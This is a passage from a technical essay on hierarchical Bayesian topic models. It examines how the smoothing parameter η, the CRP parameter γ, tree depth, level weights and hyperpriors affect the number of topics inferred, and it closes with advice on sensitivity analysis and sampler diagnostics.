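Koltcov and colleagues did not study γ, so their results show that η has a very large effect at whatever value of γ the program used, but not directly that η matters more than γ. The two-document example and the extreme values of γ used by Chen and colleagues make it likely that a tenfold change in γ would have had a smaller effect on most of these collections. Testing this directly would require varying both settings on the same documents.

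The program also tuned the level weights automatically as it ran, so a change in η could also have changed the spread of each document's words over the three levels. The reported effect of η therefore includes any adjustment in the level weights, as it would for anyone using the same software. Every topic in the tree had the same η, whereas in the journal trees η decreased from the root downwards. A tree with a broad root and narrow leaves might respond less sharply to changes in η.

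The sampler may also have contributed. Chen and colleagues point out that a standard sampler for hLDA is easily trapped. Once it has assigned a document's words to the levels of one path, those assignments fit that path so well that a better path can look worse. Some of the counts might therefore reflect where the program stopped rather than where the posterior probability is highest. The claim that the documents determine the number would still be wrong, since an analyst sees only the tree that the program returns. But with a better algorithm, the size of the tree might depend somewhat less on η.

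Labelled classes may not be the right target, because human labels reflect the purpose of whoever made them. Koltcov and colleagues accept that some classes are close enough to merge, so 14 to 20 topics could describe 20 Newsgroups and 7 to 10 could describe Lenta. By that standard, the third level of the 20 Newsgroups tree at η = 0.2, with 14–18 topics, was about right. Labels can also be too coarse. The 33 areas in the Web of Science set contain about 360 abstracts each on average, and a specialist could surely divide most of them further. Even the 1,751–2,242 leaves at η = 0.001, with five to seven abstracts each, might include many real research questions.

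The smallest trees are much harder to defend, because two second-level topics for a collection that covers computer science, psychology, medicine, biochemistry and three kinds of engineering leave out distinctions that any reader would want. The labels therefore give good grounds for rejecting the smallest trees but weaker grounds for rejecting the largest. They don't affect the main result, which is that the abstracts alone cannot have determined the number of topics, since the same abstracts produced both two thousand topics and two.

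### Flat nonparametric models

Models without a tree also have a prior on topics, and in principle the same problem. The best known is the hierarchical Dirichlet process (HDP), an extension of LDA with no upper limit on the number of topics. Despite the name, its topics do not form a hierarchy. The "hierarchical" refers to two layers of topic proportions, which Kim and Oh (2014), in *Hierarchical Dirichlet Scaling Process*, write as

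G₀ ~ DP(α, H), Gₘ ~ DP(β, G₀).

The first layer, G₀, is an infinite list of topics for the whole collection, each with a weight set by the stick-breaking described earlier. The second layer, Gₘ, gives document m its own weights for those topics. α and β set how evenly the collection spreads its weight over topics and how closely each document follows the collection. The topics are drawn from H, usually a Dirichlet distribution with smoothing parameter η. The marginal likelihood of a topic's words therefore has the same formula as in hLDA, and η again enters it through every word.

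Measurements on flat models show a smaller effect than Koltcov and colleagues found. Kim and Oh developed an extension of the HDP that also uses document labels, such as authors or subject categories. They fitted it to news stories, medical abstracts and conference papers with five values of η from 0.1 to 1, averaging over 20 runs. The model used between 50 and 100 of the 200 topics available, so the number of topics varied by at most about a factor of two across a tenfold range of η.

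That is evidence against assuming that every nonparametric topic model is as sensitive as hLDA. Part of the difference comes from the range tested, since most of the fall in the hLDA experiment took place below η = 0.2 and Kim and Oh tried nothing below 0.1. The range is probably not the whole explanation, because the third level of the 20 Newsgroups tree still shrank by a factor of three or four between η = 0.2 and η = 1. Kim and Oh also let the program optimise every setting except η, which could have compensated for some of the change. They started each run from topics produced by a few rounds of LDA, which could have kept the final numbers closer together than independent starting points would. A flat model also lets each document mix any topics, so the program doesn't have to place a whole document at once.

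A stable topic count can still differ from human judgement. Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Influence of Hyper-parameters and Regularizers of Topic Modeling*, tested several flat models on two labelled collections and found that the HDP failed to detect the labelled number of topics. This result does not isolate the effect of η. In an appendix to a preprint of their paper on hierarchical models, Koltcov and colleagues cite earlier work to say more broadly that the settings of nonparametric models can strongly influence the number of topics.

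In ordinary LDA the analyst fixes the number of topics, so η has to act in other ways. *A LDA-based approach to promoting ranking diversity for genomics information retrieval* expects a larger smoothing parameter to make LDA describe documents with fewer topics, and uses small values to get specific topics. *What else are you worried about?* (2017), a study of survey answers, held the number of topics at 15 while lowering the parameter for topic proportions from 3.33 to 0.01 and raising the smoothing parameter from 0.01 to 0.80. It describes the influence of such changes on the topics as visible but weak. The priors hardly mattered with two topics and seemed to matter most with 100. Evidently, η changes a topic model mainly through the number of topics, which the analyst sets directly in ordinary LDA.

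In *Rethinking LDA* (2009), Wallach, Mimno and McCallum recommend a prior that allows some topics to be common across the collection and others rare, with strengths that the program optimises. They found that this prior made LDA substantially more robust to the number of topics the analyst chose, but that giving some words more prior weight than others brought no real benefit.

Unequal weights for words could still affect the number of topics in a model that infers it. Buntine and Mishra's *Experiments with Non-parametric Topic Models* (2014) uses priors of this kind, including one that applies a hierarchical version of the Pitman–Yor process to the words of the topics. Such a prior lets all topics share a background distribution, so a new topic already gives more probability to words that are common everywhere. The two-document example can show the effect in simplified form. If each topic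 still has one imaginary word, as at η = 0.01, but c accounts for half of it, as it does for half of both documents, the odds for two topics rise from 3 to 1 to about 250 to 1, because the new topic already gives c a high probability. With 100 imaginary words, as at η = 1, the odds change from 101 to 1 for one topic to 1.6 to 1 for two. Both settings now favor two topics, but the odds still differ by a factor of about 160, so with a γ of 0.1 the analyst would get two topics at the lighter smoothing and one at the heavier.

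## Setting the number of levels

Most of the topic counts so far come from trees with exactly three levels. The number of levels is also a setting, and it affects the size of the tree as directly as γ and η do, because each added level splits the nodes above it again. An analyst can fix the depth before fitting, or leave it open and use level weights that make deep levels rare. Some later models are described as letting the documents determine the depth.

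### Fixing the depth before fitting

The original nested CRP of 2003 had a fixed depth. In that paper's abstract, Blei and colleagues say the model allows arbitrarily large branching factors, but they don't say the same about depth. In their later paper, they argue that there should be "no limitations such as a maximum depth", yet they cut the published journal trees at three levels for display. The sampler recovered eight of the ten simulated trees, but those trees also had three levels, so this result is not evidence that hLDA can find the right depth.

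Common software takes the depth as an input. The hLDA sampler in Mallet, a widely used text-analysis toolkit, uses a fixed number of levels, and Koltcov and colleagues list depth as one of the model's parameters. Zhang et al. (2022) developed a related tree model, with topics made of entities and predicates instead of words, and describe its prior as free of assumptions about the tree's structure "other than its depth".

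The earlier calculation for three levels shows how much this choice matters. When γ = 1, a node with n documents has on average 1/j branches containing j documents, and each branch is the root of a smaller tree. If aₖ(n) is the expected number of nodes k levels below the root, then

aₖ(n) = aₖ₋₁(1)/1 + aₖ₋₁(2)/2 + … + aₖ₋₁(n)/n,

starting from a₀ = 1. For 536 documents, this gives the following results.

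| Levels in the tree | Expected nodes at the deepest level | Expected nodes in the whole tree | Documents per node at the deepest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 32 | 22 |
| 4 | 60 | 92 | 9 |
| 5 | 115 | 207 | 5 |
| 6 | 185 | 392 | 3 |

A fourth level nearly triples the expected number of topics, and a fifth more than doubles it again. To keep a four-level tree at about 32 topics, the analyst would have to lower γ from 1 to about 0.4. When γ = 1, two documents at the same node have an even chance of taking the same branch, so any two documents share a topic at the fifth level with probability 1/16. With still more levels, documents would continue to separate, and the number of nodes at each new level would approach 536, one for each document.

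Paisley, Wang and colleagues (2015) report in *Nested Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes* that analysts typically limit nested CRP trees to three levels because the number of nodes grows exponentially with depth, which makes deeper levels hard to learn. They also point out that a document in a three-level hLDA tree has only three topics for everything it contains, so the fitted topics will probably blend several subjects. Limiting the number of levels therefore affects what the topics mean as well as how many there are.

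### Level weights that fade with depth

If the analyst sets no limit, the depth in use depends on the level weights (m, π). In the stick-breaking described earlier, the share of a document's words left for deeper levels after L breaks is

(1 − V₁) × (1 − V₂) × … × (1 − V_L).

The fractions V₁ to V_L are independent and each has mean m, so the expected share of words below level L is (1 − m)^L. For a 250-word document, the expected numbers of words are as follows.

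| Position in the path | m = 0.5 | m = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 125 | 63 |
| Level 2 | 63 | 47 |
| Level 3 | 31 | 35 |
| Below level 3 | 31 | 105 |
| Below level 8 | 0.98 | 25 |
| Below level 20 | 0.0002 | 0.79 |

Under the prior, the expected number of words in the document is less than one below level 8 when m = 0.5, and below level 20 when m = 0.25. The tree has no maximum depth in either case, but m makes levels beyond a certain point very unlikely to contain any words. A whole collection reaches somewhat deeper than a single document. The *Journal of the ACM* abstracts contain about 68,000 words, and at m = 0.5 the expected number below level 17 is less than one.

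The average share of words below a given level doesn't depend on π, but the variation between documents does. At m = 0.5, the share of words below level 8 has a standard deviation of about five times its mean when π = 1, and less than a third of its mean when π = 100. With the smaller π, most documents have no words at those levels and a few have many. A handful of unusual documents could therefore produce a deep tree.

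π also determines how far a document's own words can shift its weights. When the sampler redraws a word that it has not placed above level k, the prior probability of placing it at level k is

(mπ + other words at level k) / (π + other words at level k or below).

This is the same as starting each document with π imaginary words, of which a fraction m are at the first level. For an average *Journal of the ACM* abstract of 127 words, π = 100 adds nearly as many imaginary words as real ones. If m = 0.5 and none of the other 126 words are at the first level, the remaining word still has a 22% prior probability of going there, compared with 0.4% when π = 1. For an article of 10,000 words, π = 100 would make little difference.

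The level weights still matter when the analyst also fixes the depth, because the last level receives all the remaining weight. A three-level tree with m = 0.5 assigns 50%, 25% and 25% of the words to its levels on average, from root to leaves. With m = 0.25, it assigns 25%, 19% and 56%, so most of the words come from the leaves.

The original paper swaps the symbols m and π, so its typical values are really m = 0.5 and π = 100. In the settings for the journal trees, it labels both values m. Its formula for the sampler also has 1 − m where the definition requires m. This makes no difference at m = 0.5, but at m = 0.25 the printed formula would give the root 75% of the words instead of 25%. A 250-word document would then have, on average, less than one word below level 4, instead of less than one below level 20. A user can find out which convention a program follows by setting m = 0.9 and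 making π much larger than the length of the documents. The root should then take about 90% of the words if the program follows the definition, and about 10% if it follows the printed formula.

The words in the documents can also make the tree deeper than the weights suggest. Without a depth limit, the sampler can move a word below every other word in its document. If no other document uses that node, its topic is empty and gives every word in the vocabulary the same probability, whatever the value of η. Once the topic holds one word, the probability that it generates the same word again depends on η. With the *Journal of the ACM* vocabulary of 1,539 words, this probability is 6% when η = 0.01 but only 0.2% when η = 0.5. A new level gains words more easily when η is small, so η probably affects the depth of an unlimited tree as well as its breadth.

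### Priors meant to infer the depth

A prior over infinitely many possible depths cannot give them all equal probability, because the probabilities must add up to one. A model that infers the depth therefore still assigns some depths higher probability than others before it is fitted to any documents, so users need to know which setting controls these probabilities.

In the model that Adams, Ghahramani and Jordan (2010), in *Tree-Structured Stick Breaking Processes for Hierarchical Data*, developed, an item such as a document or an image belongs to a single node, which can be anywhere in the tree. The item starts at the root. At each node it either stops or moves on to a child, which it chooses by the CRP rule. The first item to reach a node d levels below the root stops there with probability

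1 / (1 + α₀λ^d).

A larger α₀ makes items more likely to continue past the root. The decay factor λ, which is at most 1, controls how quickly the probability of stopping rises with depth. For example, if α₀ = 10 and λ = 0.5, the probability of stopping is 9% at the root, 29% at the third level and 62% at the fifth.

Adams and colleagues inferred these settings along with the tree, but only within bounds they chose. For a tree of 50,000 small images, they allowed α₀ to vary from 10 to 50 and λ from 0.05 to 0.8. The stopping probabilities determine an item's median level under the prior at each extreme.

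| | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| α₀ = 10 | level 2 | level 5 |
| α₀ = 50 | level 3 | level 11 |

Within these bounds, the images can still affect the depth considerably. But the paper reports no fit with different bounds, so it is unclear how much the bounds affected the final tree.

Adams and colleagues also applied the model to 1,740 papers from NIPS, a machine learning conference. The tree organises papers rather than topics. Each node has its own mixture of topics from a shared flat list, whose length they fixed by hand, at 20 for the tree they display. In all ten random splits of the papers, the best tree model predicted unseen papers better than the best LDA model. This is good evidence that the tree is useful for prediction, but it doesn't test whether the model found the right depth.

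Eshima and Mochihashi (2023), in *Scale-Invariant Infinite Hierarchical Topic Model*, adapted this prior to a tree of topics where each word can stop at any node. They argue that the original version splits the deeper levels into fragments. Leaving aside the probability of stopping, they calculate that a topic at level ℓ has an expected share of about

1 / (2γ + 1)^ℓ.

At γ = 0.8, this is 38% at the root level but only 0.3% at level 6. Their solution is to multiply γ by the parent's share, so that a small node splits into fewer and larger parts. The expected share Eℓ then follows the rule

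Eℓ ≈ 1 / (2γ + 1/Eℓ₋₁).

Under this rule, 1/E increases by 2γ at each level instead of being multiplied by 2γ + 1. The share at level 6 is about 9%, roughly thirty times larger than before. The stopping probability still depends on α and λ, which the program infers along with the other settings, so the decay factor continues to control the depth.

Eshima and Mochihashi first limited their model to three levels and then allowed deeper trees. They fitted it to 80% of each collection and found the following numbers of topics.

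| Collection | Documents | Topics with three levels | Topics in the deeper tree | Levels in the deeper tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC News | 2,225 | 38 | 134 | 6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 18,828 | 31 | 203 | 6 |
| Wikipedia | 50,153 | 18 | 101 | 4, a fixed limit |

On Wikipedia, allowing one more level increased the number of topics more than fivefold. Part of the increase comes from very small topics, but the number of topics with at least 100 words still rose from 38 to 85 on BBC News, from 27 to 67 on 20 Newsgroups and from 17 to 73 on Wikipedia. The program inferred its other settings again for each fit, so those may have changed too, but an analyst who changed only the depth limit would still have reported a very different number of topics.

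It is harder to judge whether six is the right depth for the first two collections. The model stopped at six levels for both with no limit set, even though one collection has over eight times as many documents as the other. The shared depth could reflect a real similarity in how people write about news and hobbies, or come from the prior. Eshima and Mochihashi do not report a test that would distinguish these explanations, such as refitting with λ fixed at several values.

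Their measures of quality don't settle how many levels to use either. With the small topics removed, the deeper trees had less distinctive top words on all three collections. On a second measure, of how much the children of each topic differ from one another, the deeper trees scored better on BBC News, the same on 20 Newsgroups and worse on Wikipedia. The authors also asked crowd workers to pick out words that did not belong to a topic, match child topics to their parents and tell sibling topics apart. On BBC News, both the three-level and the six-level trees did at least as well as the best competing model, within statistical error, so readers could apparently make sense of either depth.

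For comparison, Eshima and Mochihashi ran the nested CRP with three levels and found 517 topics on BBC News and 2,108 on 20 Newsgroups. They describe these numbers as too large, but they used the software's default settings. In the earlier experiment, η strongly changed the number of topics on 20 Newsgroups, so the comparison tests those defaults as much as the model.

Another alternative is the recursive CRP, which Kim, Kim and colleagues (2012) present in *Modeling topic hierarchies with the recursive Chinese restaurant process* as a way to discover a topic tree "with unbounded depth and width". A document can draw on topics from the whole tree, and deeper topics are less likely. Pfeifer and Leidner (2019) explain in *Topic Grouper* that a single parameter, γ, controls both depth and branching. The analyst therefore has one fewer setting to choose, but it is harder to favor a deep, narrow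 tree. The smoothing parameter also shrinks with depth, because it is a number below 1 raised to the power of the level. If that number is 0.5, the smoothing is 0.5 at depth 1 and 0.125 at depth 3, which encourages narrower topics further down.

There is little evidence about how many levels the recursive CRP infers. According to Eshima and Mochihashi, published work on the model considers only three levels. Their own run, also limited to three, found 278 topics in the BBC News collection. They have no results for the two larger collections because 10,000 rounds of sampling took more than two weeks.

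Zavitsanos, Paliouras and Vouros (2011), in *Non-Parametric Estimation of Topic Hierarchies from Texts with Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes*, make the strongest claim. They say that their model, a hierarchy of Dirichlet processes, infers a topic tree "without making any assumption about the depth". This is overstated, since every prior on trees favours some depths. In this model, the concentration parameters of the Dirichlet processes presumably do much of what a depth setting would do. Zavitsanos and colleagues tested the model on real documents and on building ontologies, which are structured lists of concepts, and concluded that it is robust and generalises to new documents. However, trees of different depths can predict well, so good predictions are only weak evidence for the depth that a model infers.

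The nested hierarchical Dirichlet process of Paisley and colleagues has a prior that allows unlimited levels, but the tree is truncated at a fixed depth. Each word follows its own path down the tree, and a random switch at every node determines whether it stops or continues. A document can therefore use topics from several parts of the tree. Documents in a large collection of *New York Times* articles used about 12 topics on average, compared with three in a three-level hLDA tree. The switch's settings serve the same purpose as the level weights. Paisley and colleagues chose settings that give an average stopping probability of one third, which correspond to m = 1/3 and π = 1.

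The paper describes the model as "nonparametric in level as well" but does not test that property. Its experiments on 1.8 million *New York Times* articles and 2.7 million Wikipedia pages limited the tree to 20 nodes at the first level, 10 children for each of those and 5 for each child, for a total of 1,220 topics. With the switch settings used, an unlimited tree would place 30% of the words below the third level on average, but the truncated tree had only three levels. For three smaller collections the limits were 10, 7 and 5, which allow 430 nodes below a shared root, although the paper gives the total as 420.

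The truncation left plenty of room for topics, because the Wikipedia pages used only a small part of the 1,220 available. Paisley and colleagues also varied the switch settings on Wikipedia. The distribution of words over the levels moved in the direction the prior would suggest, but without major changes, and prediction quality was stable. This stability is reassuring for analysts who have already decided on three levels, but it does not show how many levels the model would have used if it could have added more.

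Pfeifer and Leidner build a topic tree without a prior on its shape. They start with each word in the vocabulary as its own topic, then repeatedly merge the two topics whose union best explains the documents, until only one remains. This method produces a deep binary tree and requires no hyperparameters. The tree contains a solution for every number of topics from one to the size of the vocabulary, so the analyst chooses where to cut it after seeing the result. On simulated documents with four true topics, the fit worsened sharply when the program merged four topics into three, which correctly indicated four topics. However, each word can belong to only one topic at any cut, so "bank" cannot appear in both a finance topic and a river topic, although it can in hLDA.

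## Learning the settings from the documents

The usual response to these problems is to infer the settings from the documents instead of fixing them by hand. Any unknown number in a Bayesian model can have a prior, so the analyst puts a hyperprior on each setting, including γ, η, m and π, and the program infers the settings together with the tree. The less information the documents contain about a setting, the more the tree still depends on the analyst's choices, and the documents contain far more information about η than about γ.

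### Hyperpriors for hLDA

Blei and colleagues use the following hyperpriors:

- m ~ Beta(α₁, α₂)
- π ~ Exponential(α₃)
- γ ~ Gamma(α₄, α₅)
- η ~ Exponential(α₆)

Each distribution matches its setting's range, since m lies between 0 and 1 and the other three can be any positive number. A gamma distribution with shape a and rate b has mean a/b.

The program updates the settings between rounds of Gibbs sampling, using Metropolis–Hastings steps. In the simplest version, it proposes a small random change to a setting. For both the old and new values, it multiplies the hyperprior density by the probability of the current tree and words given that value. If the new product is higher, the program accepts the new value. If the new product is a fraction r of the old one, the program accepts the new value with probability r and otherwise keeps the old value.

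Suppose the root restaurant has 536 documents at seven tables, and the program proposes raising γ from 1 to 2. Doubling γ doubles the weight for opening each of the seven tables, which multiplies the probability of the seating by 2⁷ = 128. The denominators of the CRP rule also grow, which multiplies it by 1/537. The seating is therefore 0.24 times as probable as before. A Gamma(1, 1) hyperprior, whose density is e^(−γ), contributes another factor of 0.37. Counting the root alone, the program would accept this proposal about 9% of the time.

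The six numbers α₁ to α₆ still need values. Blei and colleagues argue that the results are less sensitive to these values than they would be to fixed values of the settings themselves. This is plausible because a hyperprior allows a range of values, which the documents can narrow. But they cite a general textbook on Bayesian theory rather than a test on topic trees, and they don't give the six values they used.

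### From 25 topics to 140

To compare hLDA with LDA on the *Journal of the ACM* abstracts, Blei and colleagues inferred the settings from the documents, which gave trees of about 140 topics instead of 25. They divided the abstracts into five parts and measured how well a model fitted to four parts predicted the fifth. They ran LDA with various numbers of topics around 140, and hLDA predicted the unseen abstracts better than LDA did with any of those numbers.

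This is good evidence that the larger trees captured real regularities in the abstracts. It is not evidence that 140 topics are better than 25, because the comparison did not include the three-level tree. Several changes could have produced the extra topics:

- The three-level limit was gone. At γ = 1, one or two more levels could account for the whole increase under the prior alone.
- The program now inferred a single η for the whole tree instead of using a fixed value for each level. A lower value would favour more topics.
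- γ and the level weights, previously fixed, could also move.
- Each fit used only about 429 abstracts, which would by itself make the trees slightly smaller.

The paper reports neither the inferred settings nor the depth of the larger trees. To separate the effect of inferring the settings from the effect of removing the depth limit, an analyst would have to refit the three-level tree with inferred settings and the unlimited tree with the original settings.

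### How much a tree reveals about γ

The information about γ comes from the number of groups. If n documents form K groups at one restaurant, the likelihood of γ is proportional to

γ^K × Γ(γ) / Γ(γ + n).

The sizes of the groups do not appear in this formula, so seven branches of similar size give the same estimate of γ as one huge branch and six tiny ones.

For K = 7 and n = 536, the likelihood is highest at γ = 1.03. In *Prior selection for the precision parameter of Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, Vicentini and Jermyn (2025) derive the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data can determine γ. It equals the variance of K divided by γ², so the standard error of log γ is roughly one over the standard deviation of K. At γ = 1 the variance is 5.2, which gives a standard error of 0.44 and a 95% range of about a factor of 2.4 in either direction. The exact likelihood is slightly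 asymmetric and gives a range from 0.39 to 2.2. For a three-level tree, the prior alone would produce about 13 topics at the lower end of this range and about 74 at the upper end.

Adding documents reduces the factor very slowly, because the variance of K grows only with the logarithm of n. For γ near 1, the factor falls from 2.4 to 2.0 with 12,913 documents and is still 1.7 at a million.

A tree contains more information than its root, since every node that splits has its own restaurant with the same γ. The likelihoods multiply, and the variances of the group counts add up. In a typical three-level tree for 536 documents at γ = 1, the second-level restaurants raise the total variance from 5.2 to about 19.5, which reduces the factor to about 1.6. (Restaurants with a single document contribute nothing.)

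With so little information, the hyperprior can still matter. A Gamma(*a*, *b*) hyperprior has roughly the same effect as observing *a* more groups and adding *b* to the logarithm of *n*. Vicentini and Jermyn report that in 1993 West and Escobar recommended Gamma(5, 0.5) for 74 observations. Reusing it for the root restaurant, which has seven branches, would have roughly the effect of adding five branches. The posterior for γ would peak at about 1.9 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 1.0 under Gamma(1, 1). With the whole three-level tree, the peak under Gamma(5, 0.5) would be at about 1.2, so the choice of hyperprior would matter much less.

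### How much the words reveal about η

Documents contain far more information about η because every word contributes. In the earlier example of two ten-word documents, the twenty words are about 3 × 10¹⁴ times more probable at η = 0.01 than at η = 1, even if each value is paired with the grouping it favours (two topics at 0.01, one at 1). An exponential hyperprior with mean 1 changes that ratio by less than a factor of three, so a program that infers η would still favour 0.01 over 1.

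The argument that the hyperprior matters less than a fixed value therefore seems right for η. The example is extreme, since each document repeats two words from a vocabulary of 100, but a real collection has tens of thousands of words. An analyst who infers η can probably rule out most of the range over which the Web of Science tree shrank from two thousand third-level topics to two.

Even a precise estimate of η may not be useful. The model assumes that words within a topic are drawn independently from one distribution. Real writing violates this assumption, and the program may compensate by lowering η and adding topics. Koltcov and colleagues did not find a suitable η using log-likelihood on their labelled collections.

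### Inferring the groups and the settings together

The calculation for γ treated the seven branches as known. In practice, the program infers the branches using γ and infers γ from the branches. Escobar and West (1995), in *Bayesian Density Estimation and Inference Using Mixtures*, showed how to do this for a single CRP. They also showed that once the number of groups is known, the observations (here, the words) provide no further information about γ.

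The program can therefore reinforce its own grouping. If it currently has ten branches at the root instead of seven, it will tend to draw γ near 1.6 instead of 1, which raises the prior odds of opening another branch by 60%. The same happens with η. In the two-document example, the best value of η is about 0.004 if the documents have separate topics and about 0.007 if they share one, and the lower value favours separate topics more strongly.

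This circularity does little harm when the words clearly separate the groups, because a 60% change in prior odds is tiny compared with the differences of hundreds in log-probability that Chen and colleagues observed between paths. It matters for documents that fit an existing branch and a new one almost equally well.

Averaging over γ turns a hyperprior into a prior on the number of groups, usually a wider one than a fixed γ gives. For example, a fixed γ that gives an expected five groups among 100 items has a standard deviation of 1.8 groups. One of the hyperpriors that Lee calculated has the same expected count but a standard deviation of 3.2. The advantage of the wider prior is that the data can more easily move the count away from five. In some flat models, a prior on γ can also restore consistency where a fixed γ fails. But whoever sets the hyperprior still chooses where the prior on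 the count is centred.

In their own example, Escobar and West grouped 82 galaxies by velocity. Raising a fixed γ from 0.5 to 2 shifted the inferred number of components upwards, a sensitivity they describe as "marked", but barely changed the estimated distribution of velocities. They then put a Gamma(2, 4) hyperprior on γ. The posterior still mainly supported five to nine components, as it had at γ = 1, but it was more spread out, and the probability of the most likely count fell from 26% to 21%. The hyperprior included the uncertainty about γ in the answer, as an honest analysis arguably should, but did not settle the number of components. Escobar and West add that data sets this small typically contain very limited information about γ.

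In Lee's noisy simulations, a Gamma(1, 1) hyperprior gave about 1.5 clusters regardless of the true number. For data from 30 components, a hyperprior that expected 30 clusters raised the average to 25, but only because Lee knew the true number and built it into the prior.

The number of clusters also changed with the hyperprior in real data from Project STAR, a Tennessee experiment that randomly assigned children to small or regular-size classes. Lee clustered 79 schools by the estimated effect of small classes, using three hyperpriors.

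| Hyperprior on γ | Expected clusters | Average inferred clusters | Probability of a single cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(1, 1) | 4.6 | 2.0 | 56% |
| Set to expect five clusters | 5.0 | 3.1 | 20% |
| Adjusted to make one dominant group less likely | 6.2 | 4.5 | 6% |

The expected counts in the first two rows are close, but the inferred counts differ by half. The estimates for individual schools hardly changed, and the same three schools had clearly non-zero effects under the first and third hyperpriors. As with the galaxies, the prior affected the cluster count more than any other part of the result.

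### Starting from an expected number of groups

Dorazio (2009) warns in *On selecting a prior for the precision parameter of Dirichlet process mixture models* that the inferred clustering can be sensitive to the hyperprior. An analyst should therefore at least know how many clusters a hyperprior implies. In Dorazio's method for calculating a hyperprior, the analyst states a probability for each possible number of clusters, and a program finds the gamma distribution whose implied probabilities are closest to those. An analyst with no opinion gives equal probability to every number from 1 to n, the number of observations.

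Giving every number of clusters equal probability is less neutral than it sounds, because it makes 90 clusters among 100 items as likely as five. Vicentini and Jermyn calculate that the gamma hyperprior closest to producing these equal probabilities for 100 items is Gamma(0.445, 0.003), which has a mean of about 150. They also show that it matches them only roughly, and that no gamma hyperprior can match them in the limit of many items.

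Murugiah and Sweeting, in *Selecting the precision parameter prior in Dirichlet process mixture models* (2012), instead fix the probability of a single cluster (34% in their test case) and the probability of at least about 2 log n clusters (15%). They then adjust a and b to keep these probabilities the same as n changes. They also give a simpler formula, a = b = e^(−0.033n), fitted to samples of up to 25. Vicentini and Jermyn found that it fails for larger samples. For 536 documents it gives a and b of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the prior then makes it almost certain that all the documents belong to one branch.

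Lee's newer method converts an expected number of clusters and a measure of uncertainty into a gamma prior on γ. For example, a belief that 100 observations will form between 3 and 10 clusters with 80% probability gives Gamma(6.82, 4.82). The same range with 95% probability has no solution, because the CRP's own randomness would make the count vary more than that even if γ were known exactly. The method can therefore also show when an analyst's belief is incompatible with the model.

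Vicentini and Jermyn object to basing the hyperprior on a count of groups, since the result is right for only one sample size. They use the shares of the largest groups instead, which do not depend on sample size. When γ is below 1, two groups tend to hold nearly all the data, and when γ is above 2, even the largest shares are usually small. An analyst who considers γ equally likely to be below 1, between 1 and 2, or above 2 would use a Gamma(1.81, 1.04) hyperprior.

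They add that methods based on a count do not apply when several processes of different sizes share one γ, because there is no single n. A topic tree is such a case, with 536 documents in the root restaurant and perhaps three in a small branch. But an analyst can still work from the total number of topics in the tree, by calculating its expected value at each γ and averaging over the hyperprior. Someone who expects about 30 topics in three levels can look for a hyperprior that gives that average, then check whether the range of tree sizes is also plausible.

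### Settings that usually stay fixed

Analysts who infer some settings usually fix others, most commonly the depth, because most programs require a number of levels. They often fix η too. Chen and colleagues' version of hLDA takes a separate smoothing value for each level as an input, and Kim and Oh optimised every setting of their flat model except η. The parameters of the hyperpriors also remain fixed, as do the bounds that Adams and colleagues placed on the settings of their tree.

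The type of prior is usually fixed as well. A hyperprior on γ cannot turn the CRP's logarithmic growth into the faster growth of a Pitman–Yor process. Giordano and colleagues point out that the beta distribution is popular for stick-breaking because it makes the calculations easy, and that it would be hard to justify as anyone's actual belief.

Lee's results show how much a fixed setting can matter even when the program learns γ. The model has a separate prior for what clusters look like, which covers the average effect and how much clusters differ. It has the same role as the prior on topics, which η controls. When Lee widened the prior on clusters for the 79 schools and kept the third hyperprior on γ, the average number of inferred clusters fell from 4.5 to 2.9, and the probability of a single cluster rose from 6% to 32%.

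## Testing how far the tree moves when the settings change

Even when a program infers some settings, the analyst still chooses the hyperpriors and usually the depth. The direct way to find out how much these choices matter is to change them and refit the tree, which statisticians call sensitivity analysis. For a topic tree it has four steps:

1. Repeat the fit from several starting points without changing any setting.
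2. Change one setting at a time, over a range whose prior implications the analyst has already calculated.
3. Change several settings together.
4. Compare the shift between settings with the spread among repeated fits.

Some studies that followed part of this procedure found that the groups hardly changed, which seems to conflict with η's large effect on hLDA.

### Repeating the fit

Two runs of hLDA with identical settings can return trees of different sizes, so a single fit is a poor baseline. Koltcov and colleagues ran the model ten times at each value of η, which is enough for a rough idea of the spread.

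Runs should start from different trees as well as different random numbers. One run can start with all the documents on a single path, another with each document on its own path, and others can add the documents gradually in random order. If the runs that started with the smallest and largest trees end at similar sizes, the starting tree probably had little influence on the result.

Two trees of the same size can still contain different topics. In *Determination of the Number of Topics Intrinsically*, Bulatov, Alekseev and Vorontsov (2024) measured how much topics vary between fits of models without a tree. They drew five random samples, each containing half of a collection, fitted a model to each sample and compared the topics in every pair of models. They used the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of the words in two topics that appear in only one of them. Two lists of ten top words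 with six in common contain 14 different words, eight of which appear in only one list, so their distance is 8/14 = 0.57. Their program pairs up the topics of two models to make the total distance as small as possible. An analyst could do the same for each level of a tree.

### Why the sampler stays on one tree

An hLDA sampler can stay close to the first plausible tree it finds for an entire run. As described earlier, this happens because the sampler redraws a document's path with the levels of its words fixed, then redraws the levels with the path fixed.

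Suppose a document uses "cell" ten times and "virus" ten times. On its current path, the second-level topic gives "cell" a probability of 20% and the third-level topic gives "virus" 20%, so the sampler has assigned "cell" to the second level and "virus" to the third. On a second path, the second-level topic gives "virus" 30% and the third-level topic gives "cell" 30%. Each word has a probability of 0.1% in every other topic on these levels.

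With every word at its best level, the document is about 3,300 times more probable on the second path. But when the sampler considers that path, it keeps "cell" at the second level and "virus" at the third, where both are rare, so the odds against moving are about 10⁴⁶ to 1. Changing the levels first doesn't help, because on the current path each word is 200 times less probable at the other level.

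To reduce this problem, Chen and colleagues had the program choose a path in the first 32 rounds of sampling by averaging over different ways of assigning the words to levels. In the example, if each word is equally likely to be at either level, the better path is now about 3,200 times as likely to be chosen as the other. The change improved predictions of unseen words with both samplers they tested it on.

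Mistakes high in the tree are even harder for a sampler to correct. If it has merged two subjects into one topic with branches below it, separating the subjects means creating a second topic beside the first and moving some of the branches to it. Chen and colleagues point out that a sampler can hardly do this with small, local moves. Earlier researchers had added moves that split or merge whole topics, but the computation these require typically grows with the square of the number of topics.

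A stuck run is hard to recognize on its own, because the log-probability of the tree and words rises in the early rounds and then levels off, as it would if the sampler were exploring freely. To detect the problem, the analyst has to compare several runs at the same settings. If four runs settle at 24, 26, 31 and 38 topics and each then varies by only one or two, they are stuck, and the differences come from their starting points and chance. If every run instead moves between 24 and 38, the tree's size is uncertain under the posterior at those settings.

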